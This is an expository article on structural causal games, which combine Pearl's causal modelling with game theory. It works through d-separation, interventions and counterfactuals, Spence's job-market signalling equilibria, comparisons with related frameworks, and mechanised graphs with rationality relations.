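# Structural causal games: interventions and counterfactuals among strategic agents

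## Games, causal models and one worked example

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of people, firms or machines that each pursue their own goals. It can be used to work out exactly what happens if someone changes part of the situation, and what would have happened had part of it been different. It combines two theories that developed mostly separately. Causal modelling, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to shape, is about the effects of changes made from outside a system. Game theory is about agents whose best choice depends on what other agents choose. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the structural causal game.

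An example about university degrees shows why one might want both causal models and game theory. Suppose that hard-working people go to university more often than lazy ones, and that employers, who cannot see how hard an applicant works, prefer graduates for that reason. A government then assigns university places by lottery instead of letting people choose. Would employers still treat a degree as a sign of hard work? An ordinary causal model shows that a degree no longer has any connection with temperament, but it keeps the old hiring rates for graduates because it treats the employer's behaviour as fixed. Game theory allows employers to reconsider. A game theorist can write down and solve a new game that includes the lottery, but has to decide by hand which parts of the old game carry over because, as Hammond and colleagues remark, game-theoretic models usually leave causal notions implicit.

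### Reading a causal graph

A directed graph is a set of points, one per variable, with arrows between some of them. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B, and every variable you can reach from A by following arrows is a descendant of A. In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable directly causes another. Standard causal graphs contain no loops, so no variable causes itself. The hiring example starts with four variables: temperament, university, hiring and the firm's profit. Arrows run from temperament to university, from university to hiring, and from both temperament and hiring to the firm's profit. There is no arrow from temperament to hiring because the employer cannot see temperament.

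Even without numbers, the missing arrows in such a graph imply that certain variables are independent once the values of certain others are known. The rule for identifying them is called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, build the rule up from three small shapes. In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are independent once the middle variable is known. Someone who knows that a circuit is closed learns nothing more about the light bulb from the position of the switch. The same is true of a fork, A ← B → C. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two are correlated, but not among days of equal temperature. In a collider, A → B ← C, the ends start out independent and become dependent once the middle variable is known. If a college gives scholarships for musical talent or for high grades, and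 the two are unrelated in the population, they become related among scholarship holders, since a holder with no musical talent must have high grades. Learning about a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates X from Y, and the two are independent given Z whatever probabilities are assigned to the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, at least one assignment makes them dependent given Z, and in practice nearly all do.

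Temperament and hiring are independent given university, because both paths between them are blocked. Conditioning on university blocks the chain temperament → university → hiring. The other path, temperament → profit ← hiring, is blocked because profit is a collider and is unobserved. So P(hard-working | graduate, hired) = P(hard-working | graduate). Once an observer knows that the applicant is a graduate, learning that the firm hired her gives no further information about her temperament. If the observer also learns that the firm made the right decision, meaning that it either hired a hard worker or turned away a lazy one, this gives information about the collider and opens the path. The observer can then infer the applicant's temperament with certainty from the hiring decision.

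### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that determines its value from its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller has left out. X is a direct cause of Y if X appears in the equation for Y. Hammond and colleagues keep to the simplest case, in which each variable has its own noise term and the noise terms are independent. All the randomness in the model then comes from the noise terms, and their values determine the values of all the other variables.

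Pearl and colleagues give an example that is small enough to work through in full. A school randomly assigns pupils to different amounts of an after-school programme, X. H is the amount of homework a pupil does, and Y is the pupil's exam score. All three variables are measured in standard deviations from the mean.

X = U_X

H = 0.5 X + U_H

Y = 0.7 X + 0.4 H + U_Y

The score to predict for a pupil who does two units of homework depends on how the homework came about. If an observer merely finds that H = 2, the best linear guess at her score is 1.5, or 0.75 per unit of homework. Of that 0.75, 0.4 comes from the homework itself. The other 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 arises because pupils who do a lot of homework have usually also had more of the programme, which raises scores directly.

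If the school instead makes a pupil do H = 2, written do(H = 2) in Pearl's notation, the second part drops out. The do operator replaces the equation for H with H = 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into H and keeps the arrows out of it. The pupil's share of the programme is then whatever the lot gave her, which is zero on average, so her expected score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Conditioning instead selects the cases where H happens to be 2, which gives an expected score of 1.5. Most of the confusion between correlation and causation comes from treating a conditional expectation as if it were the expected result of an intervention.

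A hard intervention fixes a variable's value, while a soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with another, possibly random one. A university lottery is a soft intervention because it removes the arrow from temperament to university and decides who attends by coin toss. The share of hard workers among graduates is then the same as in the population.

An important assumption for games is what Pearl and colleagues call the absence of side effects, which means that setting a variable changes the rest of the world only through that variable's own outgoing arrows. In their counterexample, a patient forced to take a drug against her religious objections may recover differently from one who simply took it. Similarly, if an employer hears of the lottery and rewrites the hiring policy, that change is a side effect, and a model needs extra parts to cover such adaptation.

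Counterfactual questions are harder because they concern a particular case that has already happened. Joe, a pupil at the school, had X = 0.5, did H = 1 and scored Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework? Answering this takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Update the noise terms in the light of what happened. Joe's record gives U_X = 0.5, U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75.
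2. Intervene. Strike out the equation for H and write H = 2.
3. Predict, using the altered equations and Joe's own noise terms: Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

So Joe would have scored 1.9, while an average pupil made to do the same homework would score 0.8. The difference comes from how much of the programme Joe received and from the other factors specific to him that the 0.75 in U_Y represents. Here, Joe's record determines the noise terms exactly. When the evidence doesn't, the update gives a probability distribution over them, P(U | evidence), and the last step averages over it.

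*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explicitly notes that leaving out a step of the procedure answers a simpler kind of question. Without the action step, the procedure is ordinary prediction from evidence. With an action but no evidence to update on, it gives the effect of an intervention. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions partly by tense, since interventional questions are typically about what a change would bring and counterfactual ones about events that have already occurred.

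The do operator cannot answer the backward-looking questions. Pearl and colleagues show this with a model in which college and work experience produce skill, and skill alone determines salary. Suppose college adds 2 to a worker's skill, experience adds 1, and each point of skill is worth 10 in salary. A worker with skill 1 must have experience and no college. Had she gone to college, her skill would have been 3 and her salary 30. The expected salary under do(college), given skill 1, doesn't express this, because it refers to people who have skill 1 after everyone has been to college, and there are none. The counterfactual combines a worker's skill in the actual world with her salary in a different one, while an expression using the do operator describes only one world.

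Counterfactuals depend on how the modeller sets up the noise. Suppose that half of all pupils pass a test, whether or not they are tutored. In one model, a separate coin toss for each pupil decides her result, and tutoring has no effect. In a second model, the coin toss decides whether she is a pupil who passes only with tutoring or one who passes only without it. No survey or experiment can tell the two models apart, because under both of them half the pupils pass in every group. But if a pupil had no tutoring and failed, the first model implies that she would also have failed with tutoring, while the second implies that she would have passed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that the three-step procedure defines what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on the details of that model, including the noise.

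The procedure keeps the background conditions the same in the actual and imagined worlds and breaks one of the causal laws to make Joe do twice the homework. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) works out the alternative, which keeps the laws and changes the background conditions. On that reading, if Joe had done twice the homework, perhaps that would have been because he had more of the programme to begin with. Both are sensible readings of the English sentence, and Hammond and colleagues follow Pearl in adopting the first by convention.

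### The job-market game

The lottery question belongs to a well-known small game related to the model in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which started the economics of signalling. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to offer a job. In this game, university teaches nothing useful and is unpleasant, more so for a lazy worker.

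A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker, because of the lost opportunity, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
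| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree that branches at every move, here giving eight end points, with dotted lines marking the places the firm cannot tell apart. An influence diagram is more compact. It is a directed graph with three kinds of variable: chance variables, decisions, and utilities, which are the payoffs. The computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the version for several agents, the multi-agent influence diagram. For the job market, this diagram adds a fifth variable to the four in the earlier graph. The new variable is the worker's own payoff, which has arrows from temperament, university and hiring. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before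 deciding. The worker's decision has an arrow from temperament, while the firm's has one only from university. The missing arrow from temperament to the firm's decision replaces the tree's dotted lines.

What the diagram lacks is any account of how the decisions come out. That is for the agents to choose. A decision rule gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe: for the worker, the chance of going to university if hard-working and the chance if lazy; for the firm, the chance of hiring a graduate and the chance of hiring a non-graduate. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules (one each, in this game), and a policy profile is everybody's policies together. Once a profile is in place the diagram is an ordinary probabilistic model, and the probability of any course of events is a product with one factor per variable:

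P(temperament) × P(university | temperament) × P(hiring | university)

The middle factor is the worker's decision rule and the last is the firm's.

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing policy alone. In this example, how the firm should treat graduates depends on who goes to university, which in turn depends on how the firm treats graduates. Spence called this informational feedback.

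### Solving the game

Suppose the firm, after seeing whether the worker went to university, believes she is hard-working with probability q. Its expected payoff is 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 from hiring and −q from rejecting. Hiring is at least as good when 5q − 2 ≥ −q, or q ≥ 1/3. At q = 1/3 the firm is indifferent and may hire with any probability. A firm that knows nothing about an applicant has q = 1/2, so it hires.

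For the worker, only the difference between the two hiring probabilities counts. Let a be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and b the probability that it hires a non-graduate. University raises the expected value of the job by 5(a − b). A hard worker gains by going if that exceeds 1, so if a − b is above 1/5, and a lazy worker gains if a − b is above 2/5. Hammond and colleagues list three families of equilibria for this game:

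| Who goes to university | Hires a graduate | Hires a non-graduate | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | with any probability | always | 5 |
| Hard workers half the time, lazy ones never | always | with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everyone | always | with probability at most 3/5 | 7/2 |

To see that these are all of them, let the gap a − b grow from the bottom.

Below 1/5, university is not worth it for anybody. The firm then meets only non-graduates, half of them hard-working, and hires them all, so b = 1. Its policy towards graduates can be anything. There are no graduates, so the policy never affects the firm's payoff, and even a guaranteed job for graduates would not persuade a worker to go to university when non-graduates are always hired. The worker's payoff is 5.

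At exactly 1/5 the lazy stay away and hard workers are indifferent. If some of them go, every graduate is a hard worker, so a = 1 and b must be 4/5. But a firm hires with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only when it is indifferent, which means that exactly a third of non-graduates must be hard-working. If hard workers go with probability x, the hard-working share of non-graduates is (1 − x)/(2 − x), and setting this equal to 1/3 gives x = 1/2. A hard worker expects 5 − 1 = 4 from going and 5 × 4/5 = 4 from staying away, and a lazy worker who stays away also expects 4. (If none of the hard workers go, the firm hires all non-graduates and the gap cannot be positive.)

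If the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' chances of being hired were between 1/5 and 2/5, all hard workers would go to university and all lazy workers would stay away, so a degree would reveal temperament perfectly. This can't be an equilibrium, because the firm would then hire every graduate and no one else. That would make the gap 1, and lazy workers would go too, since they would lose 2 by attending and gain 5 from the job. The separation would survive if attending lowered a lazy worker's payoff by 5 or more.

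The remaining case is a gap of at least 2/5. Hard workers then always go to university. If any lazy workers stayed away, all non-graduates would be lazy and the firm would hire none of them. The gap would then be 1, and the lazy workers would want to go too. So everyone goes. Half the graduates are then hard-working and the firm hires them all, so a = 1 and b is at most 3/5. University costs the worker 1 or 2 with equal probability, so her expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. This equilibrium depends on the firm being willing to hire non-graduates with probability no higher than 3/5, although it never meets one. If the firm would believe a non-graduate was lazy with probability above 2/3, it would have good reason to reject her. Nash equilibrium doesn't constrain what the firm would believe about non-graduates when there are none.

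The middle equilibrium is a good test of the earlier claim about d-separation because everything in it is uncertain. Hard workers make up 9/17 of the people the firm hires and 1/3 of those it rejects, so hiring and temperament are correlated. Among non-graduates, though, the probabilities are 4/15 for hard-working and hired, 1/15 for hard-working and rejected, 8/15 for lazy and hired, and 2/15 for lazy and rejected. Hard workers therefore make up 1/3 of both the hired and the rejected non-graduates, as the graph requires.

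The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all three families of equilibria. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* draws from Spence the lesson that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs. In the middle equilibrium, a degree reveals that a worker is hard-working, but the firm would have hired those workers anyway and is indifferent about hiring anyone else. The worker, meanwhile, is 1 worse off than if nobody went to university. A quarter of that loss is the cost of studying, and the rest comes from jobs that non-graduates miss because the firm turns away one in five of them. When everyone goes, the worker loses 3/2, all of it from the cost of studying, and the firm learns nothing.

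## Causal models of games at three levels

The job-market diagram is enough to answer some questions about the worker and the firm, but not others. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, sorts questions about this game into the three levels of what Pearl calls the causal hierarchy. Whether having a degree is correlated with being hired is a matter of prediction. How well off a worker would be if someone forced her to go to university is a question about an intervention. Whether the firm would have hired a certain lazy worker, who in fact stayed away from university, if she had gone is a counterfactual question. Each level needs a model that contains more information than the one before, and each has a version for no agents, one agent or several:

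| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Bayesian network | influence diagram | multi-agent influence diagram |
| Intervention | causal Bayesian network | causal influence diagram | causal game |
| Counterfactual | structural causal model | structural causal influence model | structural causal game |

Every structural causal game is also a causal game, and every causal game is also a multi-agent influence diagram. A model lower in the table can therefore be used to answer every question that the models above it in the same column can, as well as others that they cannot.

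### The three definitions

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values.

A multi-agent influence diagram is a Bayesian network that leaves the probability distributions of decisions unspecified. Each decision and each utility belongs to one agent. Every chance variable and every utility has a distribution given its parents, but a decision has none until its agent chooses a decision rule. The definition requires the result to be a Bayesian network on the diagram's graph whatever decision rules the agents choose.

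A causal Bayesian network has to get interventions right as well. Suppose someone sets any group of variables Y to any values y. The new probabilities must still fit the graph, and every variable outside Y must keep its old distribution given its parents:

P(v | parents of V, do(Y = y)) = P(v | parents of V)

A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network under every policy profile.

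A structural causal game replaces the distributions of the chance variables and utilities with equations and independent noise terms, as in a structural causal model. Each decision also has its own noise term, so an agent can randomise even though her decision rule is a deterministic function of that term and what she observes. The game must become a structural causal model under every choice of these deterministic rules.

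All three definitions cover every policy profile, not just the equilibrium profile, because nobody knows at the outset which profile the agents will choose. Finding a best response means comparing the payoffs of policies that the agent may never adopt, so the model has to be right about those policies too. An intervention may also lead agents to change their policies, and the model has to be right about the new policies.

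This condition excludes a game in which universities raise their fees whenever firms adopt a policy of hiring only graduates. The worker's cost of attending would then depend on the firm's policy itself, not just on what the firm does to this particular worker. No single distribution for the worker's payoff would be right under every profile, so the modeller would have to add the university as a third agent. The condition also excludes an agent who tosses one coin before the game starts and uses the result for two decisions. Her decisions would be correlated even if no path in the graph could account for the correlation. Hammond and colleagues therefore have agents choose a separate decision rule for each decision.

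### Two predictions in the job-market game

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the probability of one thing given another is a single number. In a game it depends on the policy profile, and the job-market game has three families of Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a prediction query as a set, with an entry for each equilibrium in which the observation has a probability above zero. (They allow other assumptions about how agents choose, in which case the profiles that fit those assumptions take the place of the equilibria.)

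Suppose an observer sees that the worker went to university and wants to know her expected payoff. Her attendance rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes. In the equilibrium where hard workers go half the time and lazy ones never do, she must be hard-working, so her expected payoff is 4. In the equilibria where everyone goes, seeing her there gives no information about her temperament, and her expected payoff is still 7/2. The answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

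Suppose instead the observer learns that the worker's decision rule is "always go". Only the equilibria in which everyone goes contain that rule, so the answer is {7/2}. The observer learns more from the rule than from seeing the worker go to university, since a worker sometimes goes under many different rules.

The same method gives {4, 5} for a worker who stayed away. It gives no answer for a worker whose rule is to toss a fair coin whatever her temperament. A prediction treats the rule as evidence about which equilibrium the agents are playing, and no equilibrium contains this rule. A government could still impose the coin toss, but calculating the result would require an intervention query.

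Fox's question about correlation has a definite answer only in the middle equilibrium, where the firm hires all graduates and four fifths of non-graduates. In the other equilibria, either everyone has a degree or nobody does, so the correlation between education and hiring is undefined.

### Same predictions, different interventions

In two hypothetical companies, morale and output are always both high or both low, with probability 1/2 each. High morale causes high output in the first company, while high output causes high morale in the second. Each company has a manager who sees morale but not output and must decide whether to book extra delivery vans. Her payoff is 1 if she books them when output is high or doesn't book them when output is low, and 0 otherwise.

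In both companies, the manager's best policy is to book the vans exactly when morale is high, which earns her 1 every time. Every policy would produce the same data in both companies. Each game has only one player, so an equilibrium is a policy that is best for the manager, and both games have the same equilibrium.

Now suppose the owners throw a party that is certain to raise morale, and the manager keeps to her policy. In the first company, output is certain to be high, the manager books the vans, and she gets 1. In the second company, output is high only half the time, as before. The manager still books the vans, so her expected payoff falls to 1/2.

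A diagram with an arrow from morale to output is a correct multi-agent influence diagram of both companies, since it only has to represent the probabilities correctly. It is a correct causal game of only the first company. A causal game also requires output to keep the same distribution given its parents when someone sets morale. In the second company, the probability of high output given high morale is 1 when people observe morale but 1/2 when someone sets it. Observation alone could not distinguish the two companies, but an experiment with a few parties would.

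The example relies on morale and output both being chance variables. An influence diagram already contains some information about interventions on decisions. It has to be valid for every decision rule, including "always book the vans", and that rule has the same consequences as do(book the vans) if everyone else's policy stays fixed. Hammond and colleagues therefore place multi-agent influence diagrams between the first and second levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

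### Same interventions, different counterfactuals

A contestant on a game show presses button 0 or button 1, and then either wins a prize or doesn't. Let D be the button she presses, and let Y be 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. A machine has secretly tossed a fair coin E, which came up 0 or 1. Compare two ways of building the machine:

Machine A: Y = E

Machine B: Y = D XOR E

XOR (exclusive or) equals 1 if D and E differ and 0 otherwise. On machine A the button does nothing. On machine B the coin determines which button wins.

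The contestant wins half the time on either machine, whatever rule she follows. If her payoff is Y, she is indifferent between the buttons, and every policy is an equilibrium. Interventions don't distinguish the machines either. Forcing her to press a particular button leaves her probability of winning at 1/2, and fixing the result doesn't affect which button she pressed. The two machines are therefore identical as causal games. This assumes that nobody can observe or set the coin, which is the usual convention for noise terms. If someone could, the coin would be an ordinary variable in the graph, and an experiment would distinguish the machines.

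Suppose she pressed button 0 and won. Would she have won with button 1? On both machines, D = 0 and Y = 1 imply that E = 1. If we keep E = 1 and change D to 1, then Y = 1 on machine A, so she would still have won, but Y = 1 XOR 1 = 0 on machine B, so she would have lost. As with the tutored pupils, no experiment can settle the question. Even someone who also knew the contestant's payoffs and policy couldn't tell whether her choice of button made a difference that day.

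A structural causal game therefore requires the modeller to know or assume the equations behind the probabilities. Hammond and colleagues recommend the plain causal game to anyone who doesn't need counterfactuals or other analyses that require the equations, such as tracing an effect along one particular path.

### How the models developed

Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams for a single decision-maker since the 1970s, but for a long time they mostly avoided talking about causes because they lacked a precise definition of a cause. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (1994) set out to define causal dependence and represent it in an influence diagram. They found ordinary influence diagrams inadequate for this in two ways. They introduced causal influence diagrams, which fix one of these problems, and identified situations in which the other can be eliminated.

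In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter define causation in terms of decisions. They accept the unusual consequence that whether one thing causes another can depend on which decisions are available. They also use influence diagrams in "canonical form" to reason about counterfactuals. In this form, every chance variable that a decision affects is a deterministic function of its parents, so all the uncertainty is in variables that no decision affects. A structural causal game handles chance in much the same way.

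In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid extended influence diagrams by drawing the probability distribution behind each variable as a separate point in the graph. Hammond and colleagues note that he did not study how these distributions might depend on one another. This matters when there are several agents, because one agent's decision rule is often a response to another's. In 2003 Koller and Milch used multi-agent influence diagrams to represent and solve games efficiently, but they did not claim that the arrows were causal. Hammond and colleagues did not discuss causality in their earlier conference paper on these diagrams either. They combined the two lines of work in their 2023 paper, and they describe Heckerman and Shachter's project of uniting causal modelling with decision analysis as a precursor.

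### Interventions on game trees

An analyst can also intervene directly on a game tree by replacing the probabilities at a chance move or an agent's strategy at a decision. The intervention can come before or after the agents choose their strategies. Hammond and colleagues show how to do this by extending an earlier method for trees that contain only chance moves.

The modeller must first specify which points in the tree represent the same real-world variable. In the job-market tree, the worker's choice appears twice, once for each temperament, and the firm's appears four times. Forcing the worker to go to university means changing both of her decision points, but a standard tree doesn't mark them as the same choice.

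A tree also puts all events in a single order, even events that don't affect each other. Suppose an applicant takes a written test and has an interview, and neither affects the other. If the tree puts the test first, a modeller has to redraw it to ask what would happen if the firm chose the test based on the interview, because a new rule can only use what comes earlier in the tree. In a causal graph, she can add an arrow from the interview to the test, as long as it doesn't create a loop.

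The order matters even more for counterfactuals. The method for trees keeps what the evidence implies about events before the intervention and restores the original probabilities for everything after it. Suppose the contestant on machine B pressed button 0 and won. If the tree starts with the coin toss, the method keeps E = 1 and implies that she would have lost with button 1. Another possible tree starts with her choice, followed by a chance move that gives her the prize with probability 1/2. Both trees give the same probability of winning under every strategy. But in the second tree the chance move comes after the intervention, so the method gives her a probability of 1/2 of winning with button 1. The modeller can avoid this problem by putting all the noise at the top of the tree and having agents choose deterministic strategies, as in a structural causal game.

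If one move ends the game while another leads to several more rounds, a tree shows this plainly, whereas a graph has to include variables that are irrelevant in the shorter game. Trees are also better suited to games where variable A depends on variable B in some circumstances and B depends on A in others. Their main practical drawback is size. A game with ten yes-or-no variables, all of which take a value every time, has 1,024 end points as a tree but ten nodes as a graph.

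### Settable systems

Economists often study variables that depend on each other, such as the prices of two competing firms, but Pearl's standard model doesn't allow such loops. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, suggest that the model has had less influence in economics than elsewhere partly because it is poorly suited to optimisation, equilibrium and learning, and they extend it to cover all three. Their framework gives each variable two roles, as a cause and as a response. Each firm's price thus has a setting, which the other firm responds to, and a response, which the firm's own decision procedure produces. Each firm's response depends on the other's setting, so no variable has to be its own cause. An equilibrium is a pair of prices at which both firms' settings match their responses.

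A settable system describes in detail how agents arrive at their choices, including the procedure that selects one equilibrium if there are several. It is good for asking how a different learning algorithm or different training data would change the result, but less suited to asking whether something is true in every equilibrium. In the job-market game, the modeller would first have to specify how the worker and the firm settle on one equilibrium. The expected payoff of a worker at university would then be 4 or 7/2, depending on that specification. The causal game gives both values without requiring the modeller to know how the agents reached either equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues regard settable systems as perhaps the closest existing work to their own, and think these systems may be the better choice for studying the details of an optimisation or learning process.

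### Concurrent game structures

A concurrent game structure specifies the states a system can be in and how the agents' combined actions lead from one state to the next. Logicians use these structures to study what a group of agents can bring about. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, show how to build one from a structural causal model. They mark some variables as belonging to agents and treat each action as an intervention on the agent's variable.

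One example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. The three agents are the driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that can brake. The driver and the detector act first, which gives four possible combinations, and the assistant then either brakes or doesn't. Including the starting state, that makes 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states. If all three behave as the equations prescribe, the driver carries on, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. If the detector sends no signal, the assistant doesn't brake and the car hits the obstacle.

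The detector's signal is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome, meaning that without it the outcome would have been different. Equivalently, the detector has a strategy that brings about a collision as long as the other two follow their equations. Kerkhove and colleagues prove a general equivalence between but-for causes and strategies for avoiding an outcome, but their statement of it is slightly too strong. Their definition of a cause requires that no smaller part of it would have been enough. The detector and the assistant together have a strategy that leads to a collision, but either could cause one alone, so the pair is not a cause. The equivalence holds for groups in which every member is needed. More complicated causes only show up when the investigator holds certain other facts fixed, and she can't use the structure to find them unless she already knows which facts those are.

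This approach is useful for asking who could have prevented an accident, but not what agents would choose to do, because the agents have no payoffs. Kerkhove and colleagues say that payoffs could be added. The approach is also limited to deterministic models without loops, and each structure covers only one setting of the background conditions, so the job-market game would need one structure for a hard-working worker and another for a lazy one. The modeller would also have to write the firm's hiring policy into the equations in advance, whereas in a causal game that policy is still to be worked out.

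## How agents' policies depend on the rest of the game

In most causal models, the mechanism behind one variable can change without any other mechanism changing. If the school in the homework example changed how it assigns places on its after-school programme, an extra unit of homework would still add 0.4 to a pupil's score. Causal modellers call this the assumption of independent mechanisms, and it allows an intervention to replace one equation and keep the rest.

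Strategic agents violate this assumption. Suppose two towns play the job-market game and nobody in either goes to university. In the first town, half the workers are hard-working, so the firm expects 1/2 from hiring an applicant and −1/2 from rejecting one, and it hires everybody. In the second town, only a quarter are hard-working, so the firm expects 5 × 1/4 − 2 = −3/4 from hiring and −1/4 from rejecting, and it hires nobody. The firms have the same payoffs and observe the same thing about each applicant, but they follow different policies because their workforces differ.

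The firm's rule also depends on the worker's rule, because what a degree reveals about a worker depends on which workers get one. The job-market diagram has an arrow from university to hiring, but it doesn't show this dependence between the rules.

### Building the mechanised graph

Hammond and colleagues represent these dependencies by adding a mechanism variable to the graph for each of the five variables in the job-market diagram. Each mechanism variable's value is the decision rule or probability distribution that governs the original variable. The five mechanism variables are the share of hard workers, the worker's decision rule, the firm's decision rule, and the two functions that determine the payoffs. The share is a number such as 1/2, and the firm's rule is a pair of numbers, the probability of hiring a graduate and the probability of hiring a non-graduate.

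An arrow runs from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs. Philip Dawid's extended influence diagrams add only these arrows. Hammond and colleagues form the mechanised graph by also adding arrows between mechanism variables, to show what each agent takes into account when choosing a decision rule. The added arrows only run into decision rules, because nobody in the game chooses the share of hard workers or the payoff functions. Each of the two decision rules could depend on any of the four other mechanism variables, so there are eight possible arrows.

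If the agents play best responses, two of the eight arrows are unnecessary, for reasons the graphical test below makes clear. The remaining six include one from the worker's rule to the firm's and one back, so the mechanised graph contains a loop, although there is still none among the original five variables. Spence's informational feedback takes place between the rules, before any particular worker applies for a job.

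### Rationality relations

An arrow into a decision rule shows what the rule depends on, but not how. The modeller specifies how with a rationality relation for each decision. Given the values of the mechanism variables that point into a decision rule, the relation specifies which rules the agent may choose, and it must always allow at least one. A policy profile that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome. In the main case, the relation allows exactly the rules that are best responses to everything else in the game.

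The model uses a relation, rather than a function that gives a single rule, because an agent can be indifferent between several rules. In the equilibrium where hard workers go to university half the time, they are indifferent about going, so going with any probability is a best response. A function would have to break the tie, for example with "go if indifferent". Then every hard worker would go, only lazy workers would lack degrees, and the firm would stop hiring non-graduates. The model would lose the original equilibrium, even though nobody in it has a reason to change their policy.

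Relations can also describe boundedly rational agents. An agent who satisfices accepts any rule that is good enough, for example one whose expected payoff is within ε of the best available. In the first town, the firm loses 1 on average for each applicant it rejects instead of hiring. If ε is 1/10, it may hire any proportion of applicants from 90% upwards. Hammond and colleagues note that a relation could even describe agents who act at random or minimise their own payoffs, so "rational" means only that an agent conforms to the relation the modeller assumed.

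When each agent makes one decision, as in the job market, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria. This may not hold when an agent makes several decisions, because each relation covers one decision rule at a time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves disagree, he loses automatically.

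Suppose Bob loses if his two moves disagree, and otherwise wins if his coin matches Alice's. Alice chooses heads, while Bob submits tails and confirms tails, so he loses. If he changed only one move, his moves would disagree and he would still lose. Each of his rules is therefore a best response to everything else, including his other rule. But he would win by changing both, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. Fox and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium if Bob randomises separately at each decision.

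Even if Bob remembers what he submitted, a rational outcome under best response may still not be a Nash equilibrium. If his rule on the day is to choose tails whatever he submitted, he still can't gain by changing one rule alone. A stricter relation would help, such as one requiring his rule on the day to be the best available after either submission. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) describes the rational outcomes under best response as simply the Nash equilibria, which is right for its job-market example but too strong in general.

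### Which mechanisms matter

To see which arrows an agent's decision rule needs, write out the expected payoff from following it:

sum of P(observation) × P(action | observation) × E(payoff | observation, action)

The sum covers everything the agent might observe and every action she might take. The middle factor is the decision rule itself. Any other mechanism can affect her choice only through the first factor or the last, and d-separation can detect both. Hammond and colleagues run the test on the graph that has the mechanism variables but no arrows between them. A mechanism variable matters to a best-responding agent's rule if at least one of these conditions holds:

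- It is not d-separated from the agent's payoff, given the decision and what the agent observes before making it.
- It is not d-separated from what the agent observes.

If the agent has several payoff variables, only those that are descendants of her decision matter to her choice of rule. If there are none, she is indifferent between all her rules, and no other mechanism affects her choice.

The path share of hard workers → temperament → profit is a chain. The firm doesn't observe temperament, so knowing whether the applicant has a degree and whether the firm hired her does not block the path. The first condition therefore holds, and the arrow from the share of hard workers to the firm's rule stays. This dependence is why the firms in the two towns behaved differently.

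The arrow from the worker's payoff function to the firm's rule is removed. Every path from the payoff function passes through the worker's payoff, which is a collider on all of them. Nobody conditions on the worker's payoff, and it has no descendants, so every path is blocked and both conditions fail. Once the firm knows how workers behave, knowing why they behave that way doesn't help it choose a rule. If university became more pleasant for lazy workers, the firm might well change its hiring rule, but only because workers had changed theirs. Two other arrows represent this effect, one from the worker's payoff function to the worker's rule and one from there to the firm's rule.

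That last arrow depends on a collider too. Mishra and colleagues trace the path worker's rule → university ← temperament → profit, which opens because the firm observes university. They also find a second, shorter connection, which is that the worker's rule affects how often the firm sees a graduate at all. The full set of results is:

| Mechanism | Matters to the worker's rule | Matters to the firm's rule |
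|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers | yes | yes |
| Worker's payoff function | yes | no |
| Firm's payoff function | no | yes |
| Worker's rule | – | yes |
| Firm's rule | yes | – |

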